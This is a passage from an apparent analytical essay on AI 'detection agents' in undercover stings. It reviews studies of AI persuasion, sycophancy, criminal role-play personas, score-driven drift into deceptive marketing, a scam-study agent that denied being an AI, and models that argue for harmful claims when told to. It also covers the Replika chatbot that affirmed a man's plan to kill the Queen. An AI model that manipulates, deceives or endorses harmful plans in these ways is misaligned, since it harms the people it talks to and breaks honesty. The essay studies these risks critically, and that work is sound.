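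When instructed to manipulate, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies on public policy. When given only a goal, it did so in 8.8%. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions in what people then did, and no link between particular techniques and action. A detection agent may therefore be persuasive even if a reviewer finds no appeals to guilt or fear and no false urgency in its messages.

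### Changing minds and changing conduct

Most research on AI persuasion has measured opinions, which are easier to collect than actions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the conversations that changed opinions most also changed conduct most. Their petition experiments compared 15 combinations of model and instruction in 2025 and eight persuasion strategies in 2026. The correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 in 2025 and 0.18 in 2026, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few combinations and strategies to compare, they could have missed a moderate relationship.

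However, the ranking of the strategies supports them. Giving people facts was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, which rose by 16.2 points. Signatures rose by 21.2 points when the model helped people plan when and how they would act, and by 20.6 when it led them through a series of increasingly specific promises. A model that could mix all the methods achieved a rise of 23.7 points. All eight strategies worked, and the differences between them were modest.

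A long undercover conversation can easily take the same form as the series of promises. In Version C the agent might ask whether the clerk resents the employer, then whether the records have any value, then whether the clerk would ever consider a sale, without any single question being a plea or a threat.

Because opinions predict conduct so poorly, some alarming results are hard to interpret. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. Their judgements became stricter or more lenient, in line with the chatbot's instructions, and the shift was larger two weeks later. An agent that can make an offence seem less wrong would be a serious problem in a sting. But the study was small and measured ratings rather than behaviour, and ratings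 of how much punishment people deserved did not change.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping chatbot influenced which product people chose much more than whether they bought anything. One in five of the products on offer was sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. More than half of the participants picked one after talking to a chatbot that promoted sponsored products, even when they knew in advance that it would promote them. But the share of people who went on to buy their chosen product did not differ significantly between the groups, ranging from 30.3% to 38.7%.

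If the same holds for offences, a detection agent could more easily change what a willing person does than get an unwilling person to offend. That would be somewhat reassuring about innocent people, but less so about people like Cromitie, whose informant supplied the missiles that determined his sentence, or the men to whom the Sweetie researchers mentioned an eight-year-old sister.

### AI against professional persuaders

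English courts ask whether an undercover officer did more than an ordinary customer would. An AI agent could fail that test just by being more persuasive than any customer. Until recently, there was little evidence that AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, though the results varied widely. Its search ended in May 2025, and several of the studies used models that were already old.

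Newer models are more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a political position, the AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. No individual human was reliably more persuasive than the AI average.

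The last experiment in the series measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model, a canvasser, or a model that discussed something unrelated. The canvassers' firm had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI model by 21.3p.

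If a good human recruiter has a third of the effect of an AI agent, some of the people who agree to the agent's proposal would have refused the recruiter. Their agreement is then poor evidence of how they would respond to a real criminal, even if the agent says only things a criminal would say. This is only an analogy, since most people already approve of giving a few pence to children.

The effect on donations did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI model had a detectable effect on what they gave. The effect on opinions in the earlier experiments shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. A sting succeeds if a person agrees once, so the fading would not protect anybody. But it suggests that agreeing during a persuasive conversation may be weak evidence of a lasting readiness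 to act.

### Writing at human speed

The AI models in the debating experiments wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. An undercover persona could not use this advantage, because nobody would believe that a teenager or a data thief had typed such a long, polished message within a second.

To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also created a restricted version of the AI, which wrote messages of about 55 words after delays of about 92 seconds. The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, while the estimated difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

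The restriction seems to work by limiting how much information the AI can deliver. Checkable factual claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and across all groups the number of claims closely tracked how far opinions moved. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

A detection agent that has to pass for a person would therefore probably lose some, but not most, of its power to change opinions. The restricted AI and the coached debaters both moved opinions almost 10 points further than a neutral chat did. An agency that deployed such an AI would have roughly the persuasive power of a champion debater in all of its conversations at once.

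Another reason not to rely on slow typing is that it might leave an agent with nearly all its influence over behaviour. The researchers tested the restriction only on opinions, and the AI model that raised money for Save the Children worked without it. Slowing an AI down mainly reduces the facts it supplies, and in the petition experiments facts were the least effective way to get people to act.

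The one experiment that combined a slow, human-sounding agent with a practical request points the same way. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied a fraud in which scammers befriend people for weeks before drawing them into fake investments. Twenty-two volunteers, mainly from university circles, exchanged WhatsApp messages with two strangers for seven days. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent. It wrote informal messages of 10 to 30 words, broke long replies into bursts, added small typing errors and often waited minutes before answering. If asked, it denied being an AI.

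On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported trusting the agent more and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener", and another said the conversations were "almost addictive".

This experiment comes closest to Version C, but its figures should be treated with caution. The group was tiny, and the volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. The partners recommended different apps, so some people may have preferred a productivity tool to a puzzle. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs, whereas a real scammer or undercover officer has more practice and a stronger motive.

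More importantly, no group in the experiment received the request from a stranger, without the week of friendship. The experiment compared an AI friend with a human one, so it cannot show how much either friendship added to the request alone. Many of the volunteers might have installed the app for anyone who asked politely. A court considering entrapment would want to know whether the clerk, too, would have agreed to a simple request.

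Even so, the volunteers' comments suggest that a slow agent may still have a hold on people because it is always attentive and available. Sharon had a similar hold on Poehlman, which the federal agents had to maintain themselves for six months.

### Conversations that changed little

Talking to an AI system does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) recruited 600 people as decision-makers or advisers and kept 572 in the final sample. The decision-makers entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. The average was £25.80 after a live chat with ChatGPT, £28.30 after a chat with another participant and £30.40 without advice. These differences were not statistically significant, although people rated the AI as far more convincing than the human advisers.

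Here the AI had instructions to discuss the decision but none to push for a result. It endorsed people's plans in 87% of the conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When the researchers put the decision to the model by itself, it gave the entire £97 to charity every time. When it suggested a figure in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' average. The contrast with the petition experiments suggests that the goal an operator gives the agent matters more than conversation itself. But going along with people can do harm in some settings, and the experiment did not test what happens when someone is already leaning towards an offence and the agent endorses the plan.

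Hidden persuasion can also be weak. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary. A single open conversation on the subject moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

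A detection agent hides who it is, but it eventually has to reveal its subject by asking for the drugs or the records. From then on, the conversation is more like the open one than the hidden one. For Version C, the result still suggests that three weeks of friendly chat may do little if the agent barely mentions the records, and that the danger grows when it keeps returning to them. The English decision in *R v M* makes a similar distinction, since the officer spent weeks on friendship but asked only once.

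### Advice to cheat

The evidence so far concerns lawful acts. There is much less evidence on dishonesty, and it is older. It comes mainly from a game in which people roll a die in private and earn more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports would average 3.5 and about one in six would be a six.

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), 1,817 people played for between 50p and £3, and one in ten were paid. Before reporting, most of them read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. The researchers randomly gave them advice written by people or by GPT-J, a small early language model that the researchers had trained on human-written advice.

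Without advice, 20.7% of people reported a six, compared with 32.4% after reading AI-written encouragement to lie and 38.9% after reading human-written encouragement. The difference between the AI and human figures was not significant. Advice to be honest had no effect, whether an AI or a human wrote it. Telling people that an AI had written the text made no difference, and those who had to guess the author did no better than chance, answering correctly half the time.

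An earlier version of the experiment, reported in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), had a similar result. Players worked in pairs and earned money only if both reported the same number. The first player in each pair reported an average of 4.99 after AI-written encouragement to lie, compared with 4.22 without advice. A high report also helped the other player, so some of the lying may have been a favour. Sorrells had a comparable motive when he fetched whisky for a fellow veteran.

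These experiments show that a few sentences from a machine can make more people lie for money. The messages may work by changing how people judge lying. In 2023, people who had read encouragement to lie thought lying in the game was more common, more acceptable and easier to justify than did people who had read advice to be honest. A detection agent that tells the clerk "everyone in your department does this" offers the same kind of excuse.

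But people in the game lied a little even without advice, the sums were small, and no one could catch them. Their lies took money only from a research budget. The advice was also a fixed text, with no way to respond to people's doubts or follow up the next day. Current models in live conversation might have a larger effect, although nobody can infer its size from the results with GPT-J.

Later work has addressed other questions. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines how others treat a person who acts on bad advice. Maier and colleagues report that the source of the advice affected how responsible people seemed but not how much others would pay to punish them. Writing in November 2026, they still cited the 2023 dice game as their evidence on AI advice and dishonesty. Repeating the game with a live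 AI conversation instead of written advice would be a cheap and fairly safe way to study something closer to a sting.

### The cost of a crime

Signing a petition is lawful and takes a minute, and many people would be proud of it. A clerk who sells customer records risks losing a job and going to prison, and has to ignore the harm to the customers. A conversation that moves 20 people in 100 to sign something would probably move far fewer to commit a crime. The petition experiments provide slight evidence for this. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to raise money by clicking a button up to 100 times, persuasion added only 2.3 clicks on average, and that effect was no longer significant once they left out a single petition.

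We cannot calculate from these results how much smaller the effect on crime would be. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the model instructed to manipulate raised petition signing from 33.6% to 40.3%. That is an increase of 6.7 percentage points, or a multiplication of the odds of signing (signers divided by non-signers) by 1.34. Both descriptions fit the petition result, but they give very different predictions for rare acts. Suppose that 1% of clerks would accept a single ordinary offer for the records. If persuasion adds 6.7 points, 7.7% will accept, most of them because of the persuasion. If it multiplies the odds by 1.34, about 1.3% will accept, about a quarter of them because of the persuasion. Both calculations assume that crime responds to persuasion in the same way as petition signing, which nobody has shown.

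Researchers cannot settle the question directly without breaching research ethics. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to induce real harm in an experiment, so the evidence will probably always be limited to small or pretend offences.

Outside the laboratory, text conversations sometimes lead people to ruinous decisions. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking, and report that targets often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The study has no comparison group, and the targets believe they are making an investment rather than committing an offence. Still, given these cases, it is hard to argue that messages from a stranger can only produce acts with little at stake.

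The scammers' success also depends on choosing whom to keep talking to. They drop people who reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, and concentrate on those who are lonely, responsive and trusting. A detection agent that writes to thousands of people and continues with those who answer warmly would make much the same selection, even if nobody designed it to. The experiments report averages over ordinary volunteers, but the people who remain in a long sting may be much easier to influence, and some may resemble Poehlman, Nuttall and Korody.

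### People who already sympathise

The finding most directly relevant to entrapment comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who divided their participants by earlier opinion. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but the effect on signing was concentrated among those who had supported it from the start. The models had mostly got people to act on views they already held. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, meaning they did not commit to it in advance, so it needs repeating.

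An investigator might find it reassuring if persuasion mainly moves people who already sympathise. An agent that talks about violence or theft would then have little effect on people who are repelled by them. It would catch those who already liked the idea, and on this view they are the people the police ought to find.

The comparison group also contained supporters, who received the same petition after a neutral chat, and fewer of them signed. The additional signers in the persuaded group therefore agreed with the petition but would not have signed it that day without the persuasion. A court that treated agreement with a cause as proof that a person would have acted anyway would be wrong about these signers.

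Courts have disagreed about these people, reaching opposite outcomes for Jacobson and Cromitie. The experiment doesn't show what the law should require, but it supports the factual assumption behind the decision in Jacobson's favor, that someone can be inclined to do something and still need a push to do it. Some of the additional signers might have signed a week later anyway, or when a human campaigner asked them. Whether someone would likewise have committed a crime later would depend on whether a real recruiter ever turned up and how persuasive he was.

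The daydreaming clerk is in the same position as those supporters. To get the clerk to act, an agent would only have to help with a plan, ask for one small promise after another, and be pleasant company. It would not need to change the clerk's mind about anything. The transcript would contain plenty of evidence that the clerk had wanted to act, and all of it could be true.

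## How a detection agent can start persuading without being told to

In most of the experiments on petitions and donations, researchers had told the model to persuade people. An operator would be more likely to tell a detection agent only to find out whether somebody is breaking the law. The agent may still talk people into offences for any of four reasons: its operator rewards it for admissions, it tends to agree with whoever it is talking to, it is playing a criminal, or it never stops asking.

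### A score that rewards pressure

Suppose the operator judges the agent by how many people offer to sell it records. Without anyone mentioning persuasion, the operator could write that goal into the agent's instructions, train the agent to send more messages like those that led to offers, or keep whichever version drew the most offers.

Imagine the agent has asked the clerk whether any customer records are for sale, and the clerk has replied, "Not sure what you mean." The agent could send one of three messages next. The invented probabilities below show how likely the clerk is to respond to each by offering records, which the agent would report as an admission.

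| Next message | Clerk who already sells records | Clerk who never has |
|---|---|---|
| "No problem. I pay the usual price if you ever have any." | 40% | 1% |
| "Come on, other people in your department do it." | 55% | 10% |
| "I know you're in debt, and I want to help. One file would fix it." | 70% | 30% |

An agent that maximises its score sends the third message to either kind of clerk, because that message is the most likely to get an offer from both. An investigator who wanted to tell the two clerks apart would send the first message, since a clerk who already sells records is 40 times as likely to respond with an offer as one who never has. After the third message, the seller is only about twice as likely to make an offer. The third message also appeals to need and friendship, which the Seventh Circuit listed as possible inducements in *Mayfield*.

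There is some evidence that real models drift the same way. When Akbulut and colleagues gave a model only a goal, without telling it to use manipulative techniques, it still used some, most often appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups. Its goal was to change people's minds, which is not quite the same as having to obtain an admission.

Training on a score can have a similar effect. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes models trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and a 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behaviour. These are relative increases, so even a large one may start from a low level, and real customers might punish deception more than simulated ones did. In a sting, though,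 the operator may never learn that pressure produced an admission, so there would be little to correct the score.

### Agreeing with the suspect

Companies train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate answers that agree with them higher. Researchers call the resulting habit of agreeing with users *sycophancy*. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for users' well-being, argues that this training blurs the line between supporting a person emotionally and endorsing what they believe or plan to do.

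*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested leading models on posts from an online forum where readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. The models tended to endorse the writer's actions even when readers had condemned them. In two further studies, sycophantic answers left people more convinced they were right and less inclined to repair the relationship.

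The clerk who only daydreams might write, "Sometimes I think I should sell the lot and leave." An agreeable agent would answer that anyone treated so badly would feel the same. The agent has proposed nothing, but the clerk has now heard a supposed buyer approve of a passing thought. The law may not help the clerk much, because under Judge Kozinski's reasoning in *Poehlman*, welcoming a suspect's own hint is not inducement.

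It is less clear that agreement changes people's minds. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 British adults, most of whom spoke aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the model to hold one of these positions, or gave it no position, but never told it to persuade anyone. A comparison group recorded their views without talking to the model.

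On an 11-point scale, the model with the view that feminism had not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points towards that view, relative to the comparison group. The model with the opposite view moved them 0.38 points the other way. The model with no position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", apparently because of a leaning acquired in training. An agent may therefore influence people's opinions even if its operator gives it no opinion to defend.

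Sycophancy appeared in 87% to 98% of the conversations, depending on the group, but had no detectable link with how far opinions moved. People enjoyed sycophantic conversations more, thought the model agreed with them more, and found it more persuasive. Only about one conversation in ten lacked sycophancy, so this was a weak test of what happens without it. Still, the result suggests that agreement may matter in a sting mainly because it keeps the person talking, which gives the agent more chances to ask.

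The model also hedged more when it had to defend the position that feminism had gone too far. It did so in 89% of those conversations, compared with 56% to 66% in the other groups. It changed the subject to avoid an argument in 55%, compared with 21% to 27%, and addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of the people who disagreed with it. Yet people found it about as persuasive as the other versions. If people notice so little of how a model handles them, a suspect's account of a sting may be a poor guide to how much pressure the agent applied.

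### Sarai and the crossbow

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. For the previous three weeks, he had been talking to Sarai, a companion chatbot he had created on the Replika app. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. Sarai had no detection role, but its replies show how a chatbot can affirm a person who is planning a crime.

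*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) describes some of the exchanges between Chail and Sarai. On 5 December Chail said he was an assassin and asked whether Sarai still loved him and thought he was a good person. On 13 December he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and Sarai said it did not think so. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right. He booked a train ticket to Windsor the same day. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

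The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic, but two who took opposite sides thought the chatbot could have encouraged him. Dr Brown, who was treating him, said a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to encouragement. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, said the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced Chail's intentions.

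Sarai did not give Chail the idea. He told Professor Blackwood that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika. Hilliard found that Chail had the idea before he became mentally ill, and sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital. If Sarai had been a detection agent, the crossbow would have been strong evidence that Chail was predisposed.

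The chatbot may also have helped to stop him. On 11 December it had told Chail that his purpose was to live. He later told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and decided to give himself up, and the judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. Nobody can know whether he would have gone to Windsor without Sarai's reassurance. The case is evidence that a chatbot will affirm a plan to kill someone, but not that its affirmation can lead a person to form such a plan.

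### Playing a criminal buyer

An operator who wants to catch data thieves may give the agent the persona of a criminal buyer. A language model produces text that suits the character its instructions describe, and criminal buyers in films and novels typically propose crimes, play down the risks and pressure people who hesitate. The agent may do the same, even if the operator intended the persona only as a disguise.

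*PRISON* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in 60 scenes adapted from crime films. In one, a businessman driving back from a date with his mistress has crashed into another vehicle, and she tries to call the police. In some runs the researchers also told the model to commit a further crime, and in others they gave it only the background and the situation. Another model then checked each sentence of the responses for false statements, attempts to frame someone, psychological manipulation, faked emotion and excuses for wrongdoing.

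For every model, more than half of the sentences contained at least one of these. An explicit instruction to commit a crime raised the rate by only about 5% in most models, so the situation accounted for nearly all such sentences. The rate in harmless scenes was 0.48%, which suggests that the checking model was not labelling sentences as criminal indiscriminately.

These figures overstate the danger to a suspect. Any undercover persona makes false statements, and a character in a scene about a hidden body can say little that is honest. The models are also old. Manipulation and excuses for wrongdoing matter more than the lies, because they can give the clerk a reason to sell.

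Other studies suggest the opposite. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training makes models unconvincing as villains. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models playing a character at first comply with more harmful requests than usual, then return towards their normal behaviour as the conversation goes on. If the same happened in a sting, a long conversation would weaken the criminal persona. But *Persistent Personas?* measured how models respond to harmful requests, whereas a detection agent posing as a buyer makes them. If a vendor's agent sounds too kind to be a real criminal buyer, the vendor also has a reason to switch to a model with weaker safety training.

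### Asking again

An agent that loses nothing by asking again has no reason to stop at a refusal and can answer each one with a new approach. If each approach had a 5% chance of success regardless of what had come before, at least one of 20 would succeed 64% of the time. Someone who has refused ten times is probably harder to persuade than someone hearing a first offer, so the real figure would be lower.

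A language model can build its next message from the person's refusal, whereas a script might repeat the same line until the person blocked it. If a clerk says, "I'd get caught," the agent can explain how to avoid being caught. If the clerk says, "It would hurt the customers," the agent can say that nobody will notice. Each reply is a natural response to what the clerk said, but together they remove the clerk's reasons for refusing.

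*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined whether models persuade people who only want information or advice. The researchers simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, based on questions from online forums about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. Some simulated users asked for facts, some vented, and others argued or corrected the model. The researchers then used a language model to label persuasive techniques in the replies.

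They found at least one technique in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 comments people wrote on the same questions. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common technique, found in 68.9% of the models' replies, was an appeal to logic, which many ordinary helpful answers contain. Poungpeth and colleagues also point out that a message that uses a technique doesn't necessarily persuade anyone.

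The models tried to persuade users at about the same overall rate whatever the user's style, even when the user argued back. None of the simulated users was refusing to commit a crime, though, and a model might respond differently to one who was. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7%. This matters for a detection agent because a clerk who is wavering would be better off with an agent that gave them room to reconsider.

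The models adapted to the subject, with encouragement appearing in 53.1% of replies about mental health compared with 19.6% overall. Troubled people often need encouragement, but this also means that an agent could give the most encouragement to the people least able to resist it.

Someone has to decide when the agent should give up. Yao and colleagues describe software that instructed its model to move towards a transaction and continued each conversation until the seller revealed a way to pay or broke off contact. It had no rule for stopping when a seller was reluctant. The researchers read every message and ended the conversation themselves if a seller seemed unwilling or uncomfortable. Without them, an unwilling seller would have had to stop replying to end the conversation.

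### When models refuse

The best reason to doubt that agents will drift into soliciting crime is that many models refuse to do it even when asked. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, tested this in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told models to persuade a simulated user of 600 claims, ranging from "cake is better than pie" to encouragement to abduct people for ransom. A separate model judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. Because the test measures whether models try to persuade rather than whether they succeed, it exposes no real person to the arguments.

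In August 2025, even a cautious model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, attempted persuasion in around 30% of cases on the most harmful topics. Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated their test on newer models the following February and report in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026) that the rate had fallen to nearly zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, whereas its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had complied with only 35%.

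Gemini's behaviour also depended on how much the researchers set it to reason before answering. It attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics when it reasoned briefly and on about 25% when it reasoned at length. The two rival models stayed close to zero in both settings. Safety training can therefore stop a model from soliciting serious crime, but an operator has to test the exact model and settings it will use, and retest them after each update.

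These refusals are good evidence against the crudest danger, that an agent will recruit people for violence because someone ordered it to. They are weaker evidence that an agent wouldn't persuade the clerk to sell a customer list. Selling a list is much less shocking than kidnapping, and in the test the model's instructions contained the harmful claim. A detection agent's instructions might say only, "Find out whether this employee sells customer records." That request is legitimate, and a model could carry it out with any of the three messages in the table.

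Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, adapted the FAR.AI test by removing the order to persuade and having a simulated user express doubt about each claim. They then tried two ways of changing Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba.

One method, *steering*, strengthens a trait by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals while it runs. The researchers steered the model towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and towards persuasion. The model showed the expected character traits, but its attempts to persuade did not rise consistently, and they fell slightly on several kinds of topic. None of the steered versions argued for any of the clearly harmful claims. The result for sycophancy fits the voice study, in which agreeing with people and changing their opinions also seemed to be separate.

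The other method was *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on new examples. The researchers used about a thousand arguments on harmless subjects and left out all those that the original dataset had marked as deceptive. The model became more likely to persuade on nearly every kind of topic:

| Kind of claim | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
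| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Evading rules and human control | 25% | 33% |
| Controversial opinions | 78% | 77% |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

The rise from 0% to 4% is small, but the training examples contained nothing harmful. When Chang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on examples of an evil character, the figure for harmful acts reached 82%. They tested one small model with one set of persuasive arguments and used a language model to judge the results. Larger models with stronger safety training might be less affected.

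The experiment is still a warning to vendors, for whom the messages of successful undercover officers are an obvious source of training data. Even if all those messages were truthful and lawful, a model trained on them could learn to push people towards whatever it was discussing.

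## What a count of people caught can show

A count of admissions includes both people who would have offended without the agent and people who would not, and it rises whenever the agent persuades someone from either group. An operator whose agent has learned to push people will therefore receive more admissions, and may mistake the increase for proof that the agent is finding more offenders.

Suppose a detection agent contacts 10,000 clerks. One hundred are ready to offend, meaning they would have sold customer records without the agent's influence, and 60 of them accept its offer. Of the other 9,900, who would not have sold any, 0.2% accept in a first operation, where the agent makes a plain offer, and 2% accept in a second, where it uses a persuasive conversation. In a third operation, investigators use the persuasive conversation on only 1,000 clerks, chosen on good evidence, so that 30%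 are ready to offend.

| Operation | Ready clerks caught | Others caught | Total caught | Manufactured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain offer to 10,000 | 60 of 100 | 20 of 9,900 | 80 | 25% |
| Persuasive conversation with 10,000 | 60 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 258 | 77% |
| Persuasive conversation with 1,000 suspects | 180 of 300 | 14 of 700 | 194 | 7% |

The persuasive agent leads to more than three times as many arrests as the plain offer, but it finds the same 60 offenders and misses the same 40. The 178 additional people arrested are all clerks who offended only because the agent persuaded them.

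The example slightly understates the benefit of persuasion, which would probably win over some of the ready clerks who turned down the plain offer. If it won over 30 of them, the operation would catch 90 offenders, but 69% of the cases would still be manufactured. For each additional offender, the agent would also catch about six people who would otherwise have done nothing.

Choosing whom to contact makes the biggest difference. The third operation uses the same conversation as the second on a tenth as many people and finds three times as many offenders. A suspicion requirement, which courts impose mainly to protect the public, can therefore also make an operation more effective at detecting offenders. Meeting that requirement does not excuse the persuasion, though, because a plain offer to the same 1,000 clerks would have manufactured one or two offences instead of 14.

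### One total, three unknowns

The same calculation works for any operation. Let N be the number of people contacted and r the share of them who are ready to offend. Let a be the share of ready people who accept, and f the share of the others who accept. Then:

people caught = N × [r × a + (1 − r) × f]

manufactured share = (1 − r) × f ÷ [r × a + (1 − r) × f]

Dividing the manufactured cases by the real ones gives a simpler expression:

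manufactured cases per real offender caught = [(1 − r) ÷ r] × [f ÷ a]

The first bracket is the number of other people contacted for each ready person, and it depends on whom the agent talks to. The second is the others' acceptance rate divided by the ready people's, and it depends largely on what the agent says. For the persuasive conversation with all 10,000 clerks, the brackets are 99 and 1/30, which multiply to 3.3 manufactured cases per ready person caught. If one person in a hundred is ready and 60% of ready people accept, the agent could win over no more than about one in 1,500 of the others before manufactured cases reached a tenth of the total.

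Investigators know how many people they caught, and they know N if they keep a log. They do not know r, a or f, and they cannot work out three unknown numbers from one total. An agency that reports 258 people caught out of 10,000 may have run the persuasive operation above, in which 77% of the cases were manufactured. It may also have manufactured no cases, if 430 people were ready, 60% of them accepted, and nobody else did.

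Evidence from outside the conversations can narrow the range. The sellers whom LURE contacted on Telegram had already advertised, so r was close to 1 and the agent could have corrupted hardly any of them. Searches can also help, as they did after the Sweetie chats. If police search the homes of 100 people caught and find evidence of earlier offences of the same kind in 70 of them, they have good reason to think at least 70 were real offenders. The true number may be higher, because some offenders leave no trace. To learn how much the persuasion adds, investigators would have to give a randomly chosen group only the plain offer.

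### Probabilistic offenders

The legal scholar Richard McAdams made the argument about rare offenders in *The Political Economy of Entrapment* (2005), an economic analysis of stings. Chiao repeats his example, in which one person in 1,000 would offend without a sting. The sting would certainly catch that person, but it would also catch 5% of everyone else. Even at that low error rate, police who tested 1,000 people would arrest about 50 who would otherwise have done nothing, along with the one who would have offended. Chiao finds it hard to imagine a random test for terrorists, at a mosque or a political meeting for instance, that would spare people who were not predisposed.

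McAdams called most people "probabilistic offenders", since they are neither certain to offend nor certain not to. To allow for this, let p be a person's chance of offending without the sting over some period, and q the same person's chance of accepting the agent's offer. The share of people caught who would have offended anyway is then roughly:

sum of (p × q) for everyone contacted ÷ sum of q for everyone contacted

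This is an average of p that gives more weight to people who are more likely to accept. If persuasion raises q mostly among people with a low p, the average falls and the manufactured share grows.

The clerk who rarely met a real buyer had an even chance of accepting an ordinary offer, but only a one in 200 chance of selling records in a given year. If an agent made the offer to 1,000 such clerks, about 500 would accept, although only about five would have sold records that year without the agent. The agency would have about 500 cases to report without having used any pressure.

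On an economic view, a sting is worth its cost if it prevents enough harm. Arresting someone who had a one in 200 chance of committing a serious crime prevents very little harm compared with arresting someone who was about to commit one, but the investigation, the trial and the prison place cost just as much. Because the police get credit for the arrest and do not pay for the prison, an agency that wants more arrests will be inclined to approach people who are easy to tempt. The entrapment defence partly corrects this by making some of the easy arrests useless.

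One objection to this account is that some crimes are so harmful that even a small chance of them seems worth acting on. If a man has a one in a hundred chance of setting off a bomb that would kill 200 people, arresting him prevents two deaths on average. But this argument depends on that probability, which nobody can estimate with any confidence. It would also justify locking him up without a sting, which few people would accept.

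Someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve punishment, whether or not it does any good, will not care much about p, because on that view all 258 people in the invented example deserve punishment. Chiao assumes that prosecution is valuable only as a means to something else, and concedes that the case against creating crimes might be less clear if prosecution were valuable in itself. Even then, the agency could not say that it had found 258 offenders among the clerks, since most of them became offenders only when it spoke to them.

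The most practical objection is that stings may deter crime. If criminals know that any buyer might be an officer, some will stop dealing with strangers. An arrest may then prevent crimes by other people, even if the person arrested would never have offended without the sting. Researchers have tried to find out whether a few kinds of sting have this effect.

### Do stings reduce crime?

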